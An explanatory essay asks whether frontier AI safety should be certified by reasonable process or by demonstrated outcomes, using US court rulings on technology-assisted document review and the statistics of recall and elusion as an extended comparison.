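# Should frontier AI safety be certified by reasonable process or by demonstrated outcomes?

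## What is the difference between certifying a process and certifying an outcome?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Certification is a formal finding by a regulator, court or accredited body that a developer or system meets a standard. The finding could be that the developer behaved well or that the system is safe. A developer meets a process standard by taking specified or reasonable steps, whatever the result. To meet an outcome standard, the developer must reach a stated result but can take any steps to get there.

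A restaurant inspector applying a process standard reads the fridge temperature log, watches whether the cooks wash their hands, and checks that raw chicken has its own chopping board. An inspector applying an outcome standard counts only the customers who get food poisoning, and might allow no more than one for every 100,000 meals. A clean kitchen that receives contaminated lettuce can pass the process standard but fail the outcome standard, while a filthy kitchen can do the reverse if it goes a year without making anyone ill. The inspector can check the kitchen's routine before the restaurant opens, but can count poisonings only after people have eaten there, and the count will be too low if customers who fall ill blame something else.

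### Three kinds of regulation

Regulation scholars have older names for this choice. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work the government intervenes in: planning, acting or output. Technology-based regulation applies to acting and specifies the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation applies to output and specifies a result the firm must reach or avoid. Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures to address them. Many versions also require the firm to follow those procedures and keep records.

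| Kind of regulation | Stage | A restaurant rule | A frontier AI rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Acting | Use a separate board for raw chicken | Train the model by a prescribed method | Process |
| Management-based | Planning | Find the points where food could become unsafe, set limits, keep records | Identify the model's hazards, test for them, document the response | Process |
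| Performance-based | Output | Poison no more than one customer per 100,000 meals | Keep the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event below a stated figure | Outcome |

Technology-based and management-based rules both count as process standards here, because a firm satisfies either by what it does. Usage varies; *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), for example, uses "outcomes-based" as another name for performance-based regulation and reserves "process-oriented" for management-based regulation. Management-based rules matter most in arguments about frontier AI, because nobody yet knows a method of building models that a regulator could prescribe and rely on for safety.

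One well-documented management-based rule applies to the food industry. American meat inspectors relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is bad at detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a requirement that meat and poultry plants adopt a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A plant draws a flow chart of what happens to the food and marks each point where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit for each point, states how often it will check, and plans what to do when a check fails. The department does not have to approve the plan in advance. It can still find the plant in violation later if the plan is inadequate or the plant shipped contaminated food, so HACCP is a process standard with an outcome standard added. Other management-based rules require much less. A Massachusetts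 law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a plan for using less of them, but does not require firms to follow it.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice among the three kinds of regulation depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result and how much firms differ from one another and change over time. Performance-based rules work best when measurement is cheap. Technology-based rules work best when firms are similar and stable, since one prescription fits them all. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where measurement is expensive and firms differ or change quickly. Even there, they call its benefits only potential. A firm that does not adopt the regulator's goal can write a good plan and then avoid doing anything costly.

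Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, place AI in that last category. They argue that AI tools are too varied and change too fast for fixed prescriptions, and that the harmful outputs are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They make an exception for narrow products such as AI-assisted car brakes, which can take the same test as any other brake.

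Only part of this argument applies to frontier AI. A handful of companies build frontier models, and the catastrophes that worry regulators are fairly few, so variety is a weaker reason for process rules here than it is for AI at large. The case for process rules therefore depends mostly on the speed of change and the difficulty of measurement.

It is also hard to know whether a process standard is working against a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no cases to count. Coglianese and Crum point to measured outcomes: foodborne illness fell after HACCP, and toxic air pollution fell in states that adopted planning laws. Researchers could tell that the food rules helped because people still fell ill, but in smaller numbers.

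### Scores, harms and procedures

People often confuse a test score with the real-world harm it stands for, or with the procedure that produced it. In the restaurant, a laboratory swab of the chopping board gives a score, poisoned customers are the harm, and scrubbing the board is part of the procedure. For a frontier model, the score might be the share of questions about dangerous biology that it answers correctly. The harm would be an attack carried out with the model's help. The procedure covers how the developer trained the model and how it chose and ran the test.

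If a regulator orders developers to test every model for knowledge of biological weapons, that is a process standard, because developers comply by running the test, whatever the score. A requirement that the model score below 20 per cent looks like an outcome standard, but it regulates the test score rather than the harm itself. Whether it limits harm depends on how closely the score and the harm are correlated.

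Coglianese and Lazer accept such proxies when they correlate well with the outcome. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without a detector at the chimney. This works because chemistry determines how inputs relate to emissions, whereas nothing comparable yet links a model's test score to a number of deaths.

The link between test scores and real outcomes can break in at least two ways, both described in *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025). A firm may find ways to score well on a test while doing less about the real problem, or the use may change after the test. For example, a model that takes restaurant orders and passes them to the kitchen may seem harmless, but the owner may then use it to answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergens. A good score for taking orders doesn't show that the model can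 answer those questions correctly.

Certifying a process is different from "process supervision", which trains models by rewarding each step of their reasoning, not only the final answer.

### Catastrophic risk and the certifier

The risks at issue are much larger than food poisoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines catastrophic risk by examples such as tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a significant disruption of the social and political order. The risks it considers include cyber-attacks, help with making biological weapons, and increasingly independent systems that become difficult to control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, warns of severe and in some cases potentially irreversible harms, and adds that experts disagree about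 how probable these are.

An outcome standard for frontier AI has to be a forecast, because a catastrophe can't be undone. A city, by contrast, can count a restaurant's poisoned customers, close it and let it reopen once the kitchen is fixed. In an illustrative standard from Buhl and colleagues, an AI system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. Certifiers can't measure that chance directly, so they must infer it from tests and argument.

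Such an argument is usually called a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues hold that its conclusion must be about the outcome, so a record of good testing practice cannot by itself be the conclusion.

It is still undecided who would do the certifying. Buhl and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private certifiers that government would authorise and oversee. Developers that opted in would gain protection from tort lawsuits (claims for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball's certifiers would check that a developer had met "a heightened standard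 of care", which is a process standard. He also proposes regulating companies rather than individual models, since developers now update models almost weekly.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) also relies on private regulators, but would license them by results. Government sets the goals, the regulators develop the methods, and a regulator that performs poorly risks its licence. The outcome standard therefore applies to the regulator instead of the developer. The measurement problem remains, because government must still be able to evaluate the outcomes each regulator achieves.

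### Why document search is a useful comparison

Courts have dealt with a similar choice for years. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence at a stage called discovery. The party that holds the documents searches them and hands over the responsive ones, meaning those the other side has validly requested. A large case can involve millions of documents, so lawyers increasingly use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which machine learning sorts them into responsive and non-responsive. The search resembles a developer's assessment of its own model in four respects.

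The searcher may prefer not to find the evidence. A company accused of fraud gains nothing by finding the email that proves it. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) notes that the adversarial setting may give the reviewer "limited incentive to conduct the best possible search". Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, give a more blatant example from a suit against the gun-maker Remington by families of the Sandy Hook shooting victims. The families complained to the court that Remington had promised thousands of relevant documents, then sent more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 pictures of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socialising. An AI developer that tests its own model has the same kind of conflict, since finding a dangerous capability may delay a product.

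The other side usually cannot see what the searcher discarded. According to Guha and colleagues' account of the case law, courts tend to presume that a search was sound until the opponent can point to a specific problem, and a party generally need not hand over documents it marked as irrelevant. There are exceptions, such as the US Department of Justice's model agreements for antitrust cases, which reserve its right to look through the rejected documents. Outsiders similarly lack information about AI companies. Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity in key areas" and list safety practices and testing before release among the subjects on which information is short.

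A machine also does the sorting. In the basic form of TAR, lawyers label a first batch of documents by hand and the software learns from the labels. It then scores every remaining document by how closely it resembles the ones marked relevant, and someone chooses the score above which a document counts as relevant. Guha and colleagues point out that a single flawed model can spread its mistakes through millions of documents, which no single human reviewer could do. Generative AI is now used for this work too, and *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) compares it with the older methods. Developers of frontier models rely on machines in much the same way. In the deployment that Buhl and colleagues sketch, an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff, who may never look at what the assistant lets pass.

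Finally, to calculate what share of the responsive documents a search found, a lawyer must know how many there were. An exact count would require reading the whole collection, which the software was meant to avoid, so lawyers estimate from a sample. An AI developer is probably in a worse position. A document collection is finite, but Coglianese and Crum think it is impossible to specify in advance every use of a general-purpose model. If they are right, nobody can be sure that a list of its dangerous behaviours is complete.

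Document search also uses "certification" for both standards. The federal rules require a party to certify that it made a "reasonable inquiry", which is a process standard. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) use certification to mean a statistical guarantee that the search found a target share of the relevant documents, which is an outcome standard. They contrast it with rules of thumb, such as stopping when further searching finds fewer and fewer relevant documents.

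The comparison with frontier AI still needs testing and may not hold. All four similarities concern how hard it is to check somebody else's search, not how much harm follows if the search misses something. A miss in a lawsuit may lose the case, while a miss in frontier AI could kill tens of thousands of people.

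## What do courts require of a party that searches its own documents?

A party to a US federal lawsuit must make a reasonable search for the documents its opponent requests, and its lawyer must certify in writing that it did. No federal rule sets the share of responsive documents the search must find. Judges consider measured results mostly as evidence of whether the search was reasonable, and they disagree about when the opponent may see those results.

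### From request to signature

One side starts document discovery by sending the other a request under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that lists the kinds of documents it wants. An employee who sues over unequal pay might ask for every email about promotions in her department over five years. The employer then has to find the emails or object.

Rule 26(b)(1) limits how much the employer has to do. The emails must be relevant to a claim or defence, must not be privileged (confidential legal advice, for example), and must be "proportional to the needs of the case". Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, quote the six factors that a court weighs:

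- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the relevant information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

The expense can be large. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a case against the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems in which handling 322,524 documents from start to finish cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. Rule-makers added limits of this kind in 1983 to address what their committee called "the problem of over-discovery". In its note, reprinted in EDRM's *Rule 26*, the committee encouraged judges "to be more aggressive" in discouraging it.

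The employer then decides how to search. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute whose guidelines judges often cite, says the party with the documents is normally best placed to choose the method. The guidelines are not law, and the opponent can still object to a method but must persuade a judge.

Finally, Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign the response. Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, the signature certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's "knowledge, information, and belief formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, serves no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. The lawyer must certify that material is "complete and correct" only for disclosures, the information that each side must volunteer without a request, such as the names of likely witnesses.

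Ahmadia and colleagues observe that Rule 26 does not address whether discovery succeeded in finding a sufficiently complete and accurate body of evidence for its cost. They add that federal courts have not discussed the question often enough to give lawyers a standard for measuring success. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software and so has an interest in statistical validation, but their reading fits the text of the rule.

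### The first opinions on machine review

In 2012 Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve TAR in an opinion. The case, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), was a sex discrimination suit by five women against the advertising group Publicis and its public-relations subsidiary, MSL. MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. Both sides accepted that software could sort them, but they argued over the details.

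Senior lawyers for MSL first marked a random sample of 2,399 documents as relevant or irrelevant. They added documents from keyword searches, including 4,000 they reviewed from searches using the plaintiffs' keywords. The software learned from these examples, called the seed set, to score every document from 0 to 100. The lawyers would then run seven more rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each to see whether the software was still finding new relevant material. As a last check, they would read a random sample of 2,399 of the discarded documents. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it read during this process, including the irrelevant ones.

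Peck wanted evidence about both the process and the results. He wrote that if anyone challenged such a search, he would ask "what was done and why that produced defensible results". He might care less about the science behind the software than about whether it achieved reasonably high recall and precision, but proof of a valid process would also be important.

He applied this to MSL's budget. The company had proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at $5 each, or $200,000 in total. Peck called the proposal a "pig in a poke", meaning something bought unseen, because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked below the cut-off. "Proportionality requires consideration of results as well as costs," he said. He was prepared to order "another round or two or five or 500" if the software had not stabilized after seven rounds.

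Even so, Peck did not set a level of recall that MSL had to reach. He said that the search was "not going to be perfect" and that the goal was to do much better than the alternatives at far lower cost. The plaintiffs objected that MSL's lawyers could not certify such a search as complete. Peck replied that no lawyer could honestly certify a search of three million emails as complete, whatever the method, and that Rule 26(g) did not require it.

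In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) summarised his own 2012 ruling as approving technology-assisted review where lawyers "implemented a reasonable process" with quality control and proportionality. That is a fair summary, but the opinion gave more weight to results than the summary suggests.

Peck also praised MSL for sharing its seed set and recommended that lawyers in later cases at least discuss doing the same. Bauer (2018) cautions against reading this praise as a general requirement. But Peck had told MSL at the first conference that if it used the software, it was "going to have to give" the plaintiffs its seed set so they could see whether it was training the software properly.

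Later opinions differ on what counts as reasonable. In FHFA v. HSBC (2014), a federal housing agency's suit over mortgage securities, Judge Denise Cote wrote that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process". She held that a party could legitimately expect only a good-faith, diligent effort to produce the responsive documents that the agreed protocols uncovered. Cote was describing a standard for the process, and she said almost nothing about how much the search found.

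Peck returned to the subject in Rio Tinto v. Vale (2015). *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying it was now "black letter law", or settled law, that courts would let a producing party use TAR. He said judges were still split over whether the party had to reveal its training documents if it had not agreed to. He suggested that an opponent who could not see them might check the results of the search instead of the process, by estimating recall, looking for gaps and sampling the discard set. A later order in the same case, which Ahmadia and colleagues list, set up a validation protocol to determine whether each side had produced enough.

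In Hyles v. New York City (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR, and the city preferred keywords. Peck thought TAR was the better tool, but he relied on the Sedona principle and refused to impose it. Although he is best known for approving a reasonable process, the standard he stated here was about results. He wrote that the standard was "whether the search results are reasonable and proportional", and that it did not require perfection or the best tool.

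The difference in wording would matter if a careful search went badly, because the process would be reasonable but the results might not be. It matters less in ordinary cases, because an outcome standard needs a stated result, and judges who refer to results seldom say what result is good enough. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in the lawsuits over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, which required disclosure of recall and prevalence but set no percentage for either. An order in the litigation over teenage social media addiction required each party to "take reasonable steps to validate its review process" but specified neither the steps nor a result.

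### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In 2026 a court in California considered a generative model that needed no seed set. Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium had sued the company for monopolising the professional social networking market. LinkedIn agreed to search the files of 19 custodians, the people whose documents a party collects for a case.

LinkedIn planned to search in two stages. First it would run 25 search strings (combinations of keywords) and keep only the matching documents. Then it would use Relativity aiR, a tool that runs on a large language model, to identify which of those were responsive. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the tool compares each document's text with written instructions and returns a recommendation, a rationale and citations to the passages it relied on. Berman and colleagues add that it also lists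 assumptions or further facts that could reverse its recommendation.

LinkedIn disclosed the search strings and the tool to the plaintiffs on 15 May 2026. When the plaintiffs asked for more, LinkedIn told them that it had used no training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on which documents were responsive, and that people were checking samples from each category of aiR's decisions. The target population for aiR was 204,444 documents.

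The plaintiffs objected to the keyword stage because a responsive email that contained none of the keywords would never reach aiR. They did not object to a machine making the final decisions, and they asked the court to ban the keyword stage and make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work.

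Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of these requests in an order she signed on 30 June. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied*, she reasoned that the plaintiffs did not "argue or otherwise show" that the 25 strings were deficient, and had not claimed to have raised any concern when LinkedIn disclosed them. If they had shown that the strings were too narrow, Beeler wrote, their worry "might be warranted". Running aiR on everything would also be expensive, because two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files and all 19 would have several terabytes. She told the two sides to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if they could not agree on changes.

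Beeler applied the rule against "discovery on discovery", meaning discovery into how the other side conducted its own, to the metrics. Courts disfavour it because it seldom bears on who should win the case and seldom justifies its cost. A party can still get it by showing a "specific deficiency" in what the other side produced, but "mere speculation" is not enough. The only deficiency the plaintiffs had identified was the size of the population, 204,444 documents, and Beeler held that this did not by itself justify an audit.

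Beeler also relied on an existing order on electronic documents in the case, which required a party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. She classed aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and found that LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs more than it had to.

Beeler also sided with LinkedIn on two other disputes in the same order, according to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted to add an in-house lawyer to the list of custodians, but Beeler found the gap that her files might fill "speculative". They also wanted text messages from all 19 custodians, but their examples mostly concerned logistics or repeated what LinkedIn had already produced. Beeler invoked the Sedona principle in refusing that request. LinkedIn's voluntary decision to search messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, also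 helped its case.

The order does not bind other courts. Peck calls it the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness, but he notes that nobody challenged that use, so Beeler did not have to decide whether the model was good enough. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) argues that LinkedIn's review was defensible because of the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. LinkedIn described such a process, but Beeler did not make it disclose what the samples had found, and her ruling did not depend on how many responsive documents aiR had missed.

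Reviews like this also change what a lawyer's signature certifies. Rule 26(g) never required lawyers to read every document, but a lawyer may now sign for a review in which people read only samples. According to ComplexDiscovery, the "reasonable inquiry" then consists of how the lawyers write the instructions, draw the samples and record validation.

### FTC v. Uber and the case for seeing data

On 2 July, Thomas Hixson, another magistrate judge in the same district, partly granted a challenge by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and antitrust agency that was suing Uber. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes his order at length. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents and said it was 25 per cent finished. The FTC calculated that the total would be about 72,000, which it called "a shockingly low figure". Uber replied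 that its estimate had left out Slack messages and that the total would probably be about 156,000.

Uber's technology-assisted review (TAR) protocol had a recall rate of 75 per cent, and the FTC asked Judge Hixson to raise it to 85 per cent. He refused because Uber had to finish within 11 days and a change at that stage was "not practical or feasible". His ruling was about timing and leaves open whether 75 per cent was good enough.

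Hixson did order Uber to produce a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first seed set. The two sides disagreed about why only 10 per cent of the documents had counted as responsive. Uber said its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were defining "responsive" too narrowly. Hixson wrote, "There is no real way to answer that question without data." If the reviewers had been rejecting responsive documents, the software would have learned to reject them too, and the court could order Uber to retrain it.

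Uber also argued that the rejected documents were protected as work product, which covers lawyers' preparation for a case, because they would reveal how its lawyers thought. Hixson pointed out that the accepted documents would reveal this too, so by Uber's reasoning no reviewed document could ever be produced. Uber had relied on Winfield v. City of New York (2017), but the judge in that case ordered the city to provide a sample of 300 documents.

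Uber would have preferred a sample of the software's output. Hixson chose a sample of the seed set instead, partly because Uber could deliver it by 10 July, whereas an output sample would have to wait until production was complete. The FTC can learn from the 300 documents whether Uber trained its software badly, but not how many responsive documents the finished search missed.

The two California orders are partly compatible. The LinkedIn plaintiffs offered only a count of documents, whereas the FTC had a specific disagreement that a small sample could help settle. Berman and colleagues point out that disclosure in Schulte covered only what the existing order on electronic documents specified, and they expect courts to differ where no such order exists. But Hixson treated a disputed response rate as enough reason to look, without requiring the FTC to find a missing document first.

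District Judge John Bates in Washington went further on 10 July. In a case about alleged kickbacks to class-action settlement administrators, he allowed TAR only if the parties agreed on a protocol in advance, and he required a validation process. The defendants argued that Rule 26(g) imposes no specific validation requirement. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) quotes Bates's answer that courts routinely require some form of validation, since otherwise "discovery would be a black box". The difference from Schulte may be partly due to the stage of the case, because Bates was setting rules for future searches, while the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted Beeler to add a duty to rules already in force.

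### Why courts favour process

One reason is that the last few responsive documents can cost far more to find than the rest. Peck gave an example in an article he quoted in Da Silva Moore, in which documents scoring above 50 might contain 97 per cent of the relevant material but make up only 20 per cent of the collection. In a collection of three million documents, at MSL's price of $5 each, reading that 20 per cent would cost $3 million. Finding the remaining 3 per cent of the relevant material could mean reading everything else, for another $12 million. That expense might be justified in a $10 billion dispute but would be absurd in a $1 million one. A reasonableness standard lets the judge weigh the cost of searching against the amount in dispute, which a single recall target for all cases would not.

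Another reason is that lawyers can only estimate how many responsive documents there are, and the estimate depends on a judgment about what counts as responsive. The parties in FTC v. Uber disagreed about what counted. If Uber's reviewers were too strict, the search could have excellent recall by their definition and still miss much of what the FTC had asked for. A judge can more easily find out what steps a party took.

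Courts can also rely on an opponent who wants to find mistakes in the search. The opponent knows the case, can question witnesses under oath and may hold copies of some of the same emails, so the judge doesn't need to audit every search.

The weakness of this arrangement is that, under Schulte, the opponent has to identify a deficiency before it can see the metrics that might reveal one. ComplexDiscovery notes that one such metric, the elusion rate, can only come from data that the producing party holds. It suggests other ways to look for gaps, such as comparing the production with other sources and checking for missing custodians or broken email threads. These methods work when a missing document has left a trace, such as a reply to an email that was not produced. If aiR wrongly rejected a whole conversation that nobody outside LinkedIn ever saw, the plaintiffs would probably have no way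 to know.

Minerva26 advises parties to negotiate for the metrics at the start of a case, as the two sides did in James v. Cerebras. This is good advice for a party with something to offer in return. But subscribers suing a large company may have few documents that the company wants, so the company can refuse.

The burden argument is also weaker for metrics than for the search. Processing several terabytes would have been a real burden for LinkedIn. But its reviewers were already checking samples from each category, so it should have had most of the data for an elusion estimate, and providing one would have added little work. The better argument for Beeler's ruling is that disclosing a metric can lead to another dispute about how the party calculated it, and the court could end up spending its time on the search instead of the merits of the case.

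Hixson's sample avoids some of that trouble. Three hundred documents take little work to produce, and the FTC can read them and decide for itself whether they are responsive. An elusion estimate from Uber would have depended on the same reviewers whose judgement the FTC doubted.

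## How is the result of a document search measured, and what does a passing score prove?

In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of how well legal teams search. Lawyers and paralegals looked for documents on 51 topics in a real collection about a train accident on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. They read the results and revised each search until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the responsive documents, but on average they had found about 20 per cent.

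The searchers were probably misled by how good their results looked. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) reports that 79 per cent of the documents they retrieved were relevant. They could see that as they read, but they couldn't see the documents their search terms had missed. Keyword searching did not do much better in later tests. In trials run by the US standards institute NIST, search terms found on average 57 per cent of relevant documents in 2006, 22 per cent in 2007 and 24 per cent in 2008.

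A lawyer's confidence in a search is weak evidence that it worked, so someone has to measure the result. A good score on a well-designed check shows that the search probably did not fail badly, but not that it found the documents that matter. One popular score can be good even when the search found nothing.

### Four ratios

Take a collection of a million documents, of which 20,000 are responsive. A search selects 20,000 documents, and 16,000 of those are responsive.

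| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Discarded | 4,000 | 976,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Lawyers describe such a search with four ratios:

- **Recall** is the share of all responsive documents that the search found: 16,000 ÷ 20,000 = 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of the selected documents that are responsive: 16,000 ÷ 20,000 = 80%.
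- **Prevalence** is the share of the whole collection that is responsive: 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2%.
- **Elusion** is the share of the discard set (the documents the search set aside) that is responsive: 4,000 ÷ 980,000 = 0.41%.

Recall and precision are equal here only because the search happened to select as many documents as there were responsive ones. Selecting more documents usually raises recall but lowers precision, because the search finds more of the responsive documents and also more non-responsive ones.

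Recall is the ratio closest to what the opponent cares about, but elusion is the easiest to estimate because a lawyer only has to read a sample of the discards. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that an elusion rate of 3 per cent does not mean 97 per cent recall, because the two ratios divide by different totals. In the example above, the search missed a fifth of the responsive documents, even though fewer than one discard in 200 is responsive.

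### What a sample of the discards can show

In a real case nobody knows the figures in the "Discarded" row, so the lawyer usually estimates them by reading a random sample of about 2,400 discarded documents. A sample of that size estimates a share to within 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, which means that if the lawyer repeated the sampling many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting ranges would contain the true share. The standard formula for the sample size uses the worst case, in which half the documents are responsive: 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401.

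At an elusion rate of 0.41 per cent, a sample of 2,401 discards should contain about 10 responsive documents. Suppose the lawyer finds exactly 10. Chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer, so the 95 per cent interval for elusion runs from about 0.20 to 0.77 per cent. That is between about 2,000 and 7,500 missed documents among the 980,000 discards. If the lawyer knows that the search found 16,000 responsive documents, recall is between about 68 and 89 per cent.

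That range is wide for a sample with an advertised margin of error of 2 points. The margin applies to the share of the discard set that is responsive, and 2 per cent of 980,000 is 19,600 documents, almost as many as there are responsive documents in the entire collection. Grossman and Cormack say it is a fallacy to apply the same margin to recall, and that the mistake is common among lawyers and vendors.

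Ahmadia and colleagues work through a similar case in which a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 responsive ones. Elusion is therefore 0.67 per cent, but recall could be anywhere from 41 to 83 per cent. That range is a little too narrow, because they treat the total number of responsive documents as known when it is an estimate from an earlier sample.

A bigger sample measures recall more precisely but costs more. A simple random sample must contain about 385 responsive documents to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points. If 2 per cent of the documents are responsive, the sample must have around 19,250 documents in total, which would cost about $96,000 at the $5 a document that MSL budgeted in Da Silva Moore.

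A search can also miss thousands of responsive documents even when a sample of its discards contains none. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb, if a random sample of 300 discards contains no responsive documents, the lawyer can be 95 per cent confident that the elusion rate is at most 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of the 980,000 discards is 9,800 documents, so a search that found 16,000 responsive documents could pass this check with recall as low as 62 per cent.

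### A test that an empty search can pass

In July 2026 a federal court in California entered a search protocol that the two sides had negotiated in James v. Cerebras, a case in which authors allege that the chip-maker Cerebras trained its language models on pirated books. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, a party that uses AI to decide which documents are responsive must disclose its prompts and check a sample of the documents the AI rejected. The sample size is based on 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 2 points, and the parties expect the elusion rate not to exceed 3 per cent.

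Kelly Twigger, a lawyer who founded Minerva26, thinks these numbers are demanding, and in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* she calls the 3 per cent expectation "pretty aggressive". She is right about the work involved, since tightening the margin from the more usual 5 points to 2 makes the sample about six times larger. Whether the 3 per cent is aggressive depends on prevalence.

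A search that discarded all million documents in the example collection would have an elusion rate equal to the prevalence, 2 per cent, and would pass with zero recall. A sample of 2,400 would contain about 48 responsive documents, and Grossman and Cormack calculate the 95 per cent interval for 48 in 2,400 as 1.48 to 2.65 per cent. The whole interval is below 3 per cent, so the pass would owe little to luck.

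The next table shows the lowest recall that a 3 per cent ceiling would allow at different levels of prevalence. The figures are for a collection of a million documents and a search that selects as many documents as there are responsive ones.

| Prevalence | Responsive documents | Misses allowed | Lowest passing recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 29,400 (more than exist) | 0% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 28,500 | 43% |
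| 10% | 100,000 | 27,000 | 73% |
| 30% | 300,000 | 21,000 | 93% |

The same ceiling is strict for a collection with many responsive documents and worthless for one with few. The Cerebras parties may have expected many, particularly if they planned to run keywords first and give the AI only the matches. They also have some protection against a search that finds nothing. According to Twigger, the party must report prevalence, recall and precision along with elusion, so the opponent would notice a recall of zero. But only elusion above 3 per cent obliges the party to negotiate and correct the search. If recall were 40 per cent and elusion 1 per cent, the opponent would have to complain about a search that had not exceeded the limit.

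For the same reason, an elusion rate is nearly useless on its own. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the court in Schulte declined to compel disclosure of such estimates. The plaintiffs would have learned little from them without also knowing the size of the discard set and the number of responsive documents found.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

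In 2018, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a better-designed check in a large antitrust case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. The court had appointed an outside expert, Maura Grossman, as special master to oversee this part of the case. The check applies whether people or software reviewed the documents.

For a search that used TAR, the party divides its documents into three piles and draws a random sample from each:

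- 500 documents that the review identified as responsive
- 500 that a human reviewer rejected
- 2,000 that the software excluded, so that nobody read them

The party shuffles the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer marks each one as responsive or not without knowing which pile it came from or what anyone decided about it earlier. The party then scales the number of responsive documents from each pile up to the pile's full size and calculates recall.

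Suppose the software excludes 970,000 documents from the example collection and passes 30,000 to reviewers, who accept 20,000 and reject 10,000. The lawyer finds 400 responsive documents in the sample of 500 that reviewers accepted, 50 in the sample of 500 that they rejected, and 6 in the sample of 2,000 that the software excluded.

- Found: 20,000 × 400 ÷ 500 = 16,000
- Wrongly rejected by reviewers: 10,000 × 50 ÷ 500 = 1,000
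- Wrongly excluded by the software: 970,000 × 6 ÷ 2,000 = 2,910
- Estimated recall: 16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 1,000 + 2,910) = about 80%

A search that returns nothing fails this test because its recall is zero. The calculation also separates the reviewers' mistakes from the software's. The recall figure is still a rough estimate, since each miss in the last pile stands for 485 documents. If the lawyer had found 10 misses there instead of 6, estimated recall would have dropped to 73 per cent.

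The order describes recall of around 70 to 80 per cent as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review. Reaching that range is neither necessary nor sufficient, because adequacy also depends on how many documents the review missed and what was in them. The party must therefore hand over every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that it had not already produced or marked for production, so that the opponent can both count and read the missed documents.

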